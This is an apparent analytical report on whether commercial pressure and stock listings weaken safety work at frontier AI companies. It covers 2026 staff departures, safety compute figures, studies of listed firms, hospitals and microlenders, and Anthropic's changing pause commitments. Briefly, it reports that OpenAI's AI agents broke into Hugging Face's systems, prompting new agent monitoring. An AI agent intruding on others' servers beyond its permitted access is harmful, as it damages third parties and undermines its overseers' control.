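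In February 2026 Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, announced in a New York Times essay that she had resigned because the company had begun testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She feared that advertising revenue would tempt OpenAI to exploit what users confide and to override its own rules. Her departure fits the commercialisation argument best because she objected to a particular source of revenue. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned the same week. He wrote in a letter that people, himself included, find it hard to act on their values under constant pressure to set them aside, but he didn't criticise any particular decision by Anthropic.

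OpenAI also closed its Mission Alignment team that month, after sixteen months, and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". The team mainly kept staff and the public informed about the company's mission and did little technical research, although digidai calls it the successor to the superalignment team. Closing it therefore reduced OpenAI's safety work less than the team's name suggests. Later in 2026 Altman gave up direct oversight of safety to concentrate on data centres. Intelligibberish's blog post *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers* concludes that OpenAI had disbanded or weakened every safety team, though it concedes that companies routinely change reporting lines. The claim about every team is hard to accept given OpenAI's later spending on monitoring.

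That February, The Verge reported that a former xAI employee had called safety at the company "a dead org". Musk replied that safety was everyone's job there. That could be true of a small company with strong habits, but it leaves nobody specifically responsible for raising objections.

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Reporter.gr's *H OpenAI αρνείται ότι απέλυσε ερευνητές που προειδοποιούσαν για τους κινδύνους* reports that all three had posted publicly in September, either asking AI companies to slow down or pointing out safety risks. OpenAI said an internal review had found breaches of its rules on confidential information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety or speaking out. The Insider's *OpenAI уволила трех исследователей безопасности ИИ за «нарушение доверия»* gives the researchers' side. Korbak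 says OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate how the company's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and Korbak says talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. The researchers believe they lost their jobs for putting safety above OpenAI's short-term interests.

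Outsiders can't settle this, because OpenAI has not published what the three shared. Google gave a similar reason for dismissing Mitchell in 2021. An employee can break a confidentiality rule and also be an inconvenient critic, so it is more useful to ask whether the company would have dismissed someone else for the same breach. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees said companies must stay able to monitor their most advanced models, and OpenAI said it agreed with that principle. Whatever OpenAI's motives, its remaining researchers now have reason to be more careful with outside investigators.

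### Why counting departures is not enough

OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023 and several thousand by 2026. If ten of a company's 50 safety researchers resign in one year and ten of its 200 resign a few years later, the press can report both the same way, even though the resignation rate has fallen from 20 percent to 5 percent. Nobody outside these companies has the figures to calculate their resignation rates.

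The contracts gave people who left OpenAI before May 2024 a strong financial reason to keep quiet, so some of the later increase in public criticism may come from people being free to speak. Counts of departures also include moves to competitors, such as Leike's.

Staff who stay attract less attention than those who resign, unless they are senior. Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic, has publicly put the chance of AI killing humanity within the next decade at more than 10 percent, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that Jakub Pachocki, who replaced Sutskever as chief scientist, argued publicly for slower growth. Pachocki has far more influence over what OpenAI trains than a researcher who has resigned. But people who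 stay may also have adapted as their company changed. This would be easier to judge with information about who replaced those who left and whether the successors could still delay a launch.

### What companies report about safety resources

In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which reports the share of its AI research and development computing that went to safety. That share was about 6 percent between 13 and 20 July, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). Safety included alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and evaluations. The share was 12 percent for research done by AI agents. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because, according to The Indian Express's *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s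 work on next-generation AI*, it classed work as capability work if it served safety and capability equally.

In August, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI introduced a monitoring system that adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of whatever it covers. OpenAI said it would not bill customers for this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The system covers evaluations and training runs in which OpenAI's more capable models use tools, according to the company's announcement. In September OpenAI said it had moved 5 to 10 percent of its computing from training to safety.

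According to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic announced in November that it had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders.

| Company, 2026 | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July | 6% | Safety's share of research computing in one week |
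| Anthropic, July | 12% | Safety's share of the research computing used by AI agents in the same week |
| OpenAI, August | About 20% | Extra computing needed to monitor certain work |
| OpenAI, September | 5–10% | Computing moved from training to safety |
| Anthropic, November | More than 100 people, after dozens earlier | Employees moved to safety and security work |

The table does not show that OpenAI devotes more to safety than Anthropic, or that both fall far short of the 20 percent promised in 2023. Anthropic's 6 percent is a level, while OpenAI's 5 to 10 percent is an increase from an unstated starting point. If safety had 2 percent of OpenAI's total computing before the increase, it would have 7 to 12 percent afterwards, but if it had 10 percent, it would have 15 to 20. These totals would be lower if OpenAI meant 5 to 10 percent of its training computing alone.

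Anthropic's figure also leaves out the computing that serves customers. If research took 70 percent of a company's computing, 6 percent of research computing would be about 4 percent of the total. The companies may also count different things as safety. OpenAI monitors its own agents for dangerous behaviour, which reduces risk, but a company whose agents had broken into someone else's servers would also need that monitoring for ordinary security.

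Timing makes the comparison even harder. Anthropic measured one week in July, before the staff moves it announced in November. OpenAI shifted computing to safety after pausing some training, and The Next Web interprets a chart OpenAI published as showing that the company put its computing to other uses during the restrictions. Some of the shift to safety might therefore end when training returns to normal.

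Spending figures would be a helpful check, but the draft prospectus that Reuters saw in September didn't say how much Anthropic spends on safety. It called safety work "resource-intensive" and said the company had to divide limited funds between computing, talent and safety.

### What a usable series would need

Finding out whether commercial success crowds out safety work would require the same measurement from several companies over several years, preferably starting before they listed their shares. The measurement would have to cover whole quarters, because a company that chooses its own sample week can choose one with unusually favorable results.

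*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a way to collect the data. Each company would log every job its chips run, recording how many hours it took, what it was for, who ran it and which model and data it used. The company would convert hours on different chips into a common unit, sort the jobs into capability work and everything else, and publish the totals. Dean and Larsen admit that this basic version would be unreliable if companies had strong reasons to cheat. They think stricter auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. That may be accurate enough to detect a large slowdown in capability research, but if it means 6 percent of a company's computing, the error would be as large as the safety share Anthropic reported.

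Someone also has to decide what counts as safety work, because some work, such as training a model to follow instructions more reliably, makes the model both safer and easier to sell. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that still works when companies relabel their projects to avoid a limit. They would rather count harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up AI, and they ignore activities that need little computing. This suits their purpose of slowing capability research, but it would undercount safety work. Some safety research relies more on skilled people than on chips, as Business Today notes in *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, so it would barely appear in the log.

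A data series on safety effort therefore needs to include staff time as well. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) includes researchers' time among its proposed measures for tracking whether safety keeps pace with capability. The series should also separate alignment research from protecting the company's secrets, because any business with valuable software pays to protect its secrets.

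Both shares and absolute amounts would be useful. If safety's share of computing fell from 6 to 4 percent while the total tripled, safety researchers would have twice as much computing as before, even though the company gave them lower priority. Outside estimates could help with the total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* covers OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI.

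Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators inside the company monitor figures like these, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It also intends to publish its *Public Benefit Report* every year, which would be a natural place to report them. Yearly figures from Anthropic alone could show whether its priorities change after the listing, but explaining a change would also require comparable figures from Google DeepMind.

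### The employees' letter

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" when it launched in July 2026. A June 2024 open letter asking AI companies to protect employees who warn of risks had 13 signatories, and the four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. The industry grew a great deal between the two letters, but less than the number of signatories, which rose more than eightyfold.

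The employees' signatures are the best evidence that safety norms survived growth, at least among a sizeable group of staff. They signed after their companies had become large commercial businesses, and they presumably wanted to keep working there. They took up the phrase about two months before Amodei, the best-known chief executive to use it, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September.

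The letter is weaker evidence about the companies. The signatories were probably a minority of the people who build these systems, and signing is less risky when a thousand colleagues have signed too. It would help to know when the signatories joined. If most arrived after ChatGPT's release, the companies passed the norm on to new staff. If most were early employees, the norm may disappear as they retire. Having many signatories also doesn't guarantee influence, as Google's employees found in 2020.

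### Do valuable shares make dissent cheap or expensive?

Employees who have already sold millions of dollars of shares can more easily risk annoying their employer, so their public criticism might reflect wealth more than a strong norm of open dissent. But employees whose shares have not yet vested lose them by leaving, and criticism that lowers the company's value makes their remaining shares worth less, so many who agree with the critics may keep quiet.

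The best-documented individual cases count against the first reading. Kokotajlo expected to lose most of his family's wealth when he refused to sign. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", left before his equity had vested, according to NDTV. But people who make large sacrifices attract the most attention, so these cases may not be typical.

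OpenAI's crisis in 2023 supports the second reading, since employees backed the chief executive, whose return protected their valuable equity. That doesn't explain the 2026 letter, because a real slowdown could cost shareholders money. After Amodei's essay in September, the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $600 billion in two days, though it later recovered. But Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook quoted by Hindustan Times, thinks the largest companies' calls for caution could help them keep out smaller rivals. If so, staff with shares in those companies could gain from a slowdown that applied to every company, although they would be taking a considerable risk.

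Anthropic's listing allows a better test of how shareholdings affect employees' willingness to criticize their company. The company's value reached $2 trillion on its first day of trading and then fell to around $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, so employees who could not yet sell had a lot to lose. If wealth makes people outspoken, current staff should criticize the company publicly more often once they have sold some of their shares. Employees with large unvested holdings should speak out less than colleagues in similar jobs who have little left to vest if fear of losing shares keeps them quiet.

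## How values change in other organisations as they grow or seek profit

Anthropic listed its shares only in November 2026, so nobody can yet observe how a listing affects a frontier AI company over several years. Many technology firms, hospitals and small lenders have gone through similar changes. Research on them suggests that moving towards profit changes what an organisation works on and whom it serves, but the evidence that it causes serious harm is less consistent.

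### How long founders' values last

In *Social Structure and Organizations* (1965), the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe pointed out that organisations founded in the same period tend to resemble each other, and to stay alike for decades. He compared American industries by the era in which they first appeared and found that their workforces still reflected it, for instance in how much they relied on family labour or professional administrators. He thought early features might survive because they still worked well, because tradition and vested interests protected them, or because the organisation faced too little competition to need to change. His evidence was a pattern across whole industries, so it can't show which explanation is right.

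Researchers now call this imprinting. In *Imprinting: Toward a Multilevel Theory*, Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik (2013) reviewed the work that followed and defined the term more strictly, as a process in which an organisation takes on features of its surroundings during a short period when it is unusually open to influence, and keeps them after the surroundings have changed. They also argue that such periods can recur at major transitions, so a stock market listing could leave its own imprint. Their review doesn't test this.

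James Baron, Michael Hannan and Diane Burton (2001) came closer to a test in *Labor Pains*, a study of young technology firms in Silicon Valley. They asked how each founder had thought about what would tie people to the firm, how it would choose them, and how it would coordinate their work. Some founders wanted staff who fitted the culture and would stay for years, while others wanted the most talented people they could find and gave them a lot of freedom. The researchers then compared each founder's approach with the one the firm's current leaders described.

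Firms that had changed their founders' model lost more employees, especially the longest-serving ones, and this turnover hurt the firms' later performance. That helps explain why early values often survive. But if leaders change the model anyway, the people who remember the old one are the most likely to leave, so fewer remain to defend it. The departures of early safety staff from OpenAI fit this pattern.

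The study is limited evidence about safety. A firm in trouble may change its model and lose staff for the same reason, and a founder's views on hiring are not a commitment to avoid harm.

### Separating the effect of a listing from its timing

Firms tend to go public when they are doing unusually well. In the three years before filing, the firms in Shai Bernstein's sample that later listed produced patents that other inventors cited 89 percent more often than comparable patents. Some decline from that level is likely whether or not a firm lists, so anyone who simply compared a firm before and after its listing would wrongly attribute the whole decline to the stock market.

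Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, dealt with this by comparing firms that went public with firms that filed to do so but withdrew. A draft with the same title, Bernstein (2011), covers 1,488 firms that listed and 323 that withdrew, all of which held patents and filed between 1985 and 2003. The two groups were at a similar stage of life, but this comparison is also flawed, because the firms that withdrew may have had worse prospects.

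So he looked for something unrelated to the quality of firms' research that would push some of them to withdraw. He used the Nasdaq's movement in the two months after each firm filed, when companies market their shares to investors and many withdraw if prices fall. The index rose by 3 percent on average for firms that completed their listing and fell by 6 percent for those that withdrew. Two similar firms can file in the same year, one just before a rise and the other just before a fall, and end up with different owners largely by luck.

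Bernstein's draft explains the next step with three kinds of firm. "Sure things" have the best research ahead of them and list whatever the market does. "Long shots" have the worst and always withdraw. "Sensitive" firms list only if the market rises. Suppose the three kinds are equally common, the market is equally likely to rise or fall, and their future research would score 9, 3 and 6 points respectively if they stayed private. Suppose also that listing lowers any firm's score by 2 points. (These scores are made up.)

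| Kind of firm | If the market rises | If the market falls |
|---|---|---|
| Sure thing | Lists, scores 7 | Lists, scores 7 |
| Sensitive | Lists, scores 4 | Withdraws, scores 6 |
| Long shot | Withdraws, scores 3 | Withdraws, scores 3 |
| Average score | 4.67 | 5.33 |

Listing lowers the score by 2 points for each firm whose decision depends on the market. The two columns can be compared because each contains the same mix of firms, and the average score is 0.67 points lower when the market rises than when it falls. Two thirds of firms list when the market rises and one third when it falls, so a rising market changes the decision of one firm in three. Dividing the 0.67-point drop by one third gives the 2-point effect. Firms that list average 6 points and those that withdraw average 4, but this gap doesn't measure the effect of listing because the better firms were more likely to list.

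Economists call the market movement an instrument. It works only if it affects later research solely through the decision to list. That condition would fail if, for example, a falling market also signalled that a technology had poor prospects. Bernstein therefore compared each patent with others granted in the same year and technical field, so that a slump affecting the whole field would largely cancel out. He also checked that the firms that met a sharp fall looked like the other firms that filed that year. Finally, he found that market movements just after each firm's decision didn't predict its later research, which is what one would expect if the earlier movements mattered only because they changed the decision.

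Bernstein found that going public reduced the novelty of a firm's research, measured by citations to its patents, by about 40 percent over five years. The number of patents did not change. The firms also bought more technology, and acquired patents came to make up almost a third of their portfolios. In the draft version of the paper, inventors at listed firms were 18 percent more likely to leave, and those who stayed produced less novel work, although the firms also attracted new inventors. A simple comparison of firms that listed with firms that withdrew their plans to list missed the decline, because it showed almost no difference between them.

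A separate study in the Journal of Marketing Research, described in *Want your company to remain innovative?* (2015), also found that firms innovated more conservatively after listing, though they introduced more innovations. A later comparison of about 3,400 European firms, which used a similar instrument, found that firms became more profitable after listing, sold more per employee and expanded into more countries. This looks like a shift towards selling existing products, and the extra profit could help fund other aims.

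None of these studies measured safety. Research can become less novel without becoming more dangerous, and a company that pursued fewer AI breakthroughs might be safer. But long-term safety research may still be cut because, like the work these firms scaled back, it is uncertain and hard to explain to shareholders. OpenAI reportedly moved resources from experimental research to ChatGPT while it was still private, so a company can make the same shift without going public.

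Bernstein's estimate also applies best to firms whose decision to list depends on the market. He notes that firms in great need of capital probably list whatever the market does, and Anthropic's computing bills may put it in that group. But he got similar results when he used only extreme market movements, which affect the decisions of many more firms, so the result doesn't seem to depend on a few unusual cases.

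### Trust in managers at listed firms

*The value of corporate culture* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2015) comes closer to measuring values. It examines whether employees trust their managers and finds that publicly traded firms are less able to sustain integrity.

A fuller version, Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2013), describes the data. The Great Place to Work Institute, which ranks employers, had surveyed staff at more than 1,000 American firms. Two of its questions concerned the integrity of senior managers, including whether they keep their word. After the researchers allowed for industry, location, size and the make-up of the workforce, listed firms scored 0.21 standard deviations lower than private ones. If the scores follow a bell curve, a typical listed firm would rank at about the 42nd percentile of similar private firms. The gap is modest, and many listed firms would score above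 the average private one.

The paper suggests several ways a listing could cause this. A chief executive's statements to shareholders also reach employees, who notice if the two groups hear different things. Openly punishing a manager who breaks the company's rules shows staff that the rules matter but may lead investors to suspect a wider scandal, so the chief executive has a reason to do it quietly. Share prices may also be slow to reflect the value of an honest culture, while the cost of keeping one reduces profits immediately.

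However, the study compares different firms at one time, so its main result can't establish whether a strong culture causes good performance or the reverse, as Klein (2013) points out in *Guiso, Sapienza, and Zingales on Corporate Culture*. The comparison between listed and private firms has the same weakness. Firms whose managers were already less trustworthy might have been keener to list, and firms also differ in age and ambition in ways the controls may miss. The study has no equivalent of the market movements that Bernstein used.

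Firms backed by venture capital showed no drop in integrity when they went public. Firms with a shareholder owning at least 5 percent scored lower on integrity, which counts against a possible explanation that Guiso and colleagues considered for the venture capital result, that a large investor takes a longer view. Standard measures of good corporate governance made little difference.

They also looked at the values companies advertise. About 85 percent of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, had a web page on their culture, and 70 percent of companies claimed integrity or respect as a value. These claims had no significant relationship with performance, perhaps because any company can make them, but employees' own judgments did. A company's public statement of its values is therefore poor evidence that its staff believe it.

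The paper opens with Goldman Sachs, whose former vice president Greg Smith said it had lost integrity because it changed from a partnership to a listed company. Goldman disputed his account, and it still ranked among the institute's 100 best employers, based on the average opinion of its staff. His case illustrates the risk of relying on one departing employee's account.

### Hospitals that became for-profit

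Hospitals are a closer parallel to OpenAI's restructuring, because many American nonprofit hospitals have become for-profit companies and still provide the same kind of service. Researchers can also measure what happens to patients.

The best-known study of hospitals that became for-profit found no harm to patients. *Association Between Hospital Conversions to For-Profit Status and Clinical and Economic Outcomes* (Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha, 2014) followed 237 hospitals that converted and compared them with 631 that did not (HealthDay, *Hospital Conversion to For-Profit Status Ups Financial Margins*, 2014). It matched each converting hospital with up to three others of similar size, location and teaching status, and used records from 2002 to 2010 (Times Republican, *From non-profit to for-profit*, 2016). Most of the hospitals that converted were small or medium-sized (AJMC, *Financial,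 Clinical Outcomes for Hospitals Converting to For-Profit Status*, 2014).

The converted hospitals' finances improved. Their quality of care, death rates and share of poor or minority patients did not change relative to the other hospitals. But older data, from the 1990s, generally linked conversion to higher death rates as well as higher margins, according to The Incidental Economist's *What happens when hospitals flip to for-profit status?*

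Many of the converting hospitals were struggling, and their new owners often brought money. If that money improved care while the pursuit of profit made it worse, the two effects could cancel out. Joynt and her colleagues would then have good evidence of what happens when a struggling hospital converts, but not of how the profit motive alone affects care.

Herpfer, Lin and Maturana (2024), in *Corporate Behavior When Running the Firm for Stakeholders*, tried to isolate the profit motive. They followed 5,064 American hospitals that began as nonprofits, of which 509 became for-profit between 1991 and 2019, and used differences in state law as an instrument for conversion. Some states required the attorney general, another agency or both to approve a conversion, and some also had planning laws requiring review of major changes in ownership and investment. Hospitals in states with more of these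 hurdles were less likely to convert, regardless of their own circumstances. The laws had little effect on mergers in general, and both Republican and Democratic governors had signed them.

Conversion led hospitals to spend less on emergency rooms and treat fewer patients on Medicaid. Medicaid is the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, and it often pays less than the care costs. The hospitals added surgical intensive-care beds, which are profitable, and reduced other kinds. Nearby nonprofit hospitals then received more emergency patients and had higher costs, an effect that a study of the converted hospitals alone would not have measured.

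Herpfer and colleagues found no link with local death rates. The hospitals' total profits did not rise significantly either, because they lost donations, grants and tax exemptions. Some of the estimated effects are so large that they are hard to believe. For example, emergency spending is estimated to fall by about $55,000 per bed, more than the sample average of about $40,000. Herpfer and colleagues suggest that their method picks out hospitals in severe financial trouble, where the effects may be larger. The direction of the result is therefore more reliable than its size, and the paper is still a draft.

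The draft also suggests that the law was partly responsible for behaviour that people might have credited to nonprofit hospitals' values. American tax law requires these hospitals to provide services such as an emergency room open to everyone, and these were among the services that hospitals cut once the requirement ended. In the smaller group of hospitals with board data, conversion also reduced the likelihood of having a doctor on the board by 37.5 percentage points. The attorneys general overseeing OpenAI tried to avoid a similar loss by attaching conditions to the restructuring of its for-profit arm, as the more careful states had done.

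*The Impact of Privatization* (Duggan, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) examined 258 government hospitals that passed to private operators between 2000 and 2018. The new operators cut jobs, raised prices and favoured more profitable patients, and deaths among older patients rose. The paper estimates that these privatisations caused about 920 additional deaths a year and saved local governments $694 million, or roughly $750,000 for each additional death. Duggan told SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, that the profit motive can make care more efficient but can have "adverse effects for the least profitable patients".

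These hospitals had belonged to governments, so the findings may not apply to private nonprofits, and the evidence on deaths is still mixed. Both newer studies found that less profitable patients lose access to care. Joynt and her colleagues did not find this, perhaps because they compared the share of poor patients at each hospital instead of isolating the effect of profit. Someone who runs a struggling hospital could reasonably give their result more weight, since the alternative to conversion may be closure.

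### Microfinance and the Compartamos listing

Microfinance institutions lend small sums to people ordinary banks ignore, especially poor women in rural areas. Many began as charities and later sought profit, which made them an obvious place to look for mission drift. An institution that drifts should start lending to richer customers, who borrow more, so its average loan should grow.

Mersland and Strøm (2010), in *Microfinance mission drift?*, tested this with 11 years of data. They studied 379 institutions in 74 countries, according to MicroCapital. Besides loan size, they checked whether lenders had moved towards cities, towards men, or away from group lending.

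Across the industry, the average loan had not grown, and lenders had not shifted towards cities or individual borrowers. But an institution's loans tended to get larger when its average profit per loan rose, and also when its costs rose, since a small loan takes almost as much work as a large one. Mersland and Strøm therefore recommend more attention to costs. An efficient lender can keep serving poor customers without giving up its income, which supports the idea that commercial success and a social mission can go together.

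Average loan size is an imperfect measure, however. A lender might make large loans to richer customers to subsidise small ones to the poor, and its average would rise even though it had kept its mission. The sample also covered only institutions that rating agencies had assessed, which may be better run than the rest.

The case of Compartamos, a Mexican lender, turned this into a public argument. Compartamos started as a charity in 1990, became a for-profit company in 2000 and listed its shares in 2007. Its existing owners sold about 30 percent of the company for roughly $450 million, and none of that money went into new loans. Richard Rosenberg (2007), in *CGAP Reflections on the Compartamos Initial Public Offering*, calculated that the original investors had earned about 100 percent a year for eight years, largely because poor borrowers paid very high interest. Muhammad Yunus, who founded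 Grameen Bank and won the Nobel Peace Prize for his work on microcredit, condemned the listing.

Compartamos was charging high interest rates before it listed, so the listing can't explain them. It had used much of the profit to grow, and had roughly ten times as many customers in 2006 as in 2000. A charity that relied on donations would have struggled to match that. To find out whether customers benefited, Manuela Angelucci, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2015), in *Microcredit Impacts*, randomly chose which areas of Mexico Compartamos would expand into, at an annual interest rate of about 110 percent. They surveyed more than 16,000 households and found neither large benefits nor strong evidence of harm. The lender's claim to be transforming lives and its critics' fear that it was ruining them both look exaggerated, at least for the average borrower.

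### What applies to AI companies

Founder control may protect a company from some of the pressure that Bernstein describes. His draft compares firms whose chief executive also chaired the board, and was therefore harder to remove, with other firms. After listing, research novelty fell by about 20 percent in the first group, which was too little to distinguish from chance, and by 64 percent in the second. The founders of Anthropic and Google are even harder to remove, since public shareholders cannot outvote them. However, the comparison covers a small group of firms and concerns managers' freedom to pursue ambitious research, which they could also use to take greater risks.

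Founders' votes also don't prevent changes among the staff. Google warned in its prospectus, quoted in Bernstein's draft, that early employees might lack a financial reason to stay because their share options had fully vested, and that differences in wealth could harm its culture. Founder control did not remove either problem. Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales's result on large shareholders doesn't settle the matter, because a typical large shareholder has money at stake in proportion to its votes. Anthropic's founders get most of their power from a share with no financial value, an arrangement that must be rare in any sample of ordinary companies.

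The older research is harder to apply to AI companies because they change so quickly. Few of the organisations studied are likely to have grown as fast as OpenAI has since 2023. Newcomers who quickly outnumber the early staff could weaken a founding imprint even if no investor interfered. The effects of a stock market listing, however, may appear slowly. In Bernstein's data, firms that listed differed clearly from those that withdrew their filings only from the second year after filing. If Anthropic followed the same pattern, few effects would show before 2028, and by then it might have released several more generations of models.

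OpenAI doesn't provide the comparison that Bernstein used, even though it filed for a listing in 2026 and remains private. With only one pair of companies, their other differences don't average out, and OpenAI chose its own timing. It also still plans to list, so any comparison may last only a year or so.

The hospital research is most relevant to harm to people who bring in no revenue. Patients without good insurance lost services because treating them did not pay, and neighbouring hospitals absorbed some of the cost. If a criminal starts an epidemic with an AI model's help, someone who dies in it may never have used the model, so the company that made it loses no customer. Ordinary competition gives the company even less reason to prevent such deaths than a hospital has to treat the poor, who live nearby and can complain to local officials.

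Rare disasters are also much harder to study than hospital care. People die in hospitals every day, so researchers can detect a small change in the death rate across a few hundred hospitals. An AI company could raise its yearly chance of causing a catastrophe from 1 percent to 2 percent and probably still not have caused one a decade later. A finding of no harm, like the one Joynt and her colleagues reported, would therefore be much less reassuring about such dangers. Researchers would have to rely on earlier signs, such as whether the company still tests its models as thoroughly as it once did.

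## Why companies weaken their published safety promises

Outsiders rarely see how carefully an AI company tests its models, but they can read its safety framework and compare each version with the last. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, and all twelve frameworks included provisions for updates. Some companies have used updates to weaken their commitments. Anthropic did so most visibly in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to stop training new models if its safeguards fell behind.

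### How a safety framework works

Most frameworks start from a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model would become much more dangerous. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set one threshold at the point where a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic tested its models against these thresholds. If it couldn't show that a model fell well short of one, it had to treat the model as having crossed it.

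When a model crosses a threshold, the company must have certain safeguards in place. Anthropic called the safeguards for its weapons threshold ASL-3. They had to withstand persistent attempts to misuse the model and to stop criminals from stealing its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If a company can't provide the safeguards, its framework may require it to halt deployment or development. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and for halting development in eight.

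At Anthropic, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the safeguards are good enough. They also propose changes to the company's safety policy, which the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Because nobody outside has to agree, a company that falls short of its own framework can either improve its safeguards or change the requirement.

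On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to stop theft by employees with access to the systems that handle model weights. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. Anthropic argued that so few employees could steal a model that they hardly affected the risk, but the timing is evidence that the revision was convenient. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that Anthropic also applied ASL-3 before it knew whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. This is evidence that the company followed a burdensome rule when it was unsure the rule applied.

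### Two companies deciding whether to pause

Suppose companies A and B each have a model that needs safeguards they haven't built yet. Every month, each company either pauses or continues. The table gives invented monthly scores for everything a company cares about, including its income and its fear of a disaster.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A 6, B 6 | A −2, B 10 |
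| **A continues** | A 10, B −2 | A 2, B 2 |

Each company scores 4 points more by continuing, whatever the other does. If A promises to pause regardless of what B does, B can continue and gain 10 points a month while A loses 2. A can then raise its score from −2 to 2 by breaking the promise. Both companies then get 2 points, although each would have had 6 if both had paused.

A can keep a promise to pause regardless of what B does if A is so far ahead that it loses little by pausing alone. If A scored 3 for pausing alone instead of −2, it would rather keep its promise than race B and score 2.

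Now suppose each company promises to pause only while the other does. If both keep the promise for a year, each earns 72 points. If B cheats and A finds out after three months, B earns 10 points a month for three months and 2 a month for the remaining nine, or 48. If A takes nine months to find out, B earns 96. B gains by cheating only if it can hide it for more than six months.

Outside verification can make the conditional promise work. An inspector who checks both companies every quarter limits undetected cheating to three months, which is too short to be profitable. The inspector also protects B from a false accusation that would restart the race.

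Inspection works less well if both companies know when the pause will end. With five months left, B would earn 34 points by cheating for three months before A responded, but only 30 by pausing. A conditional promise is therefore weakest when a company believes the race is nearly over.

The scores in the table could also represent influence instead of money. Two nonprofits could have the same scores if each trusted only itself to handle powerful AI.

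### Anthropic's pause promise, 2023 to 2026

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original 2023 promise, which applied whenever Anthropic's models outgrew its ability to keep them safe. Under that policy, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments.

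In October 2024 Anthropic widened this exception. A footnote in version 2.2 kept the wider form, under which Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. So well before version 3.0, whether Anthropic would pause depended partly on what other companies did.

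Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still firmly promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with a similar model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, in which case it will delay until its own protections match theirs.

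| Version | Pause provision in the policy's words | When it applied |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" | When safety procedures fell behind, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.2, May 2025 | "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" | When a model in training matched one that needed ASL-3 security, unless Anthropic lowered the standard because of a rival |
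| 3.0, February 2026 | "We will delay AI development and deployment as needed to achieve this" | When Anthropic had a clear lead, or all relevant competitors had strong safety measures |
| 3.4, July 2026 | "we would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" | In all other cases |

The two remaining promises also apply only to "highly capable" models. In version 3.0, this meant models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Anthropic still promised protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for models that could help an amateur make a known chemical or biological weapon. It therefore kept a safeguard it already had but gave up a general promise about safeguards it had yet to develop.

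Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. It made the policy stricter by giving the trust power to demand an outside review of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Other changes loosened it. In version 3.0, the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons covered a model that could significantly help an expert-backed team. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) instead requires that the model be able to replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic said the new threshold described the threat better, but it is also harder to reach.

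The line about strongly considering a pause dates from April, and Anthropic called it mostly a clarification. It requires very little of the company. But Anthropic did delay models later in 2026, so a weaker written promise doesn't always lead to less restraint.

### Rules that depend on a competitor

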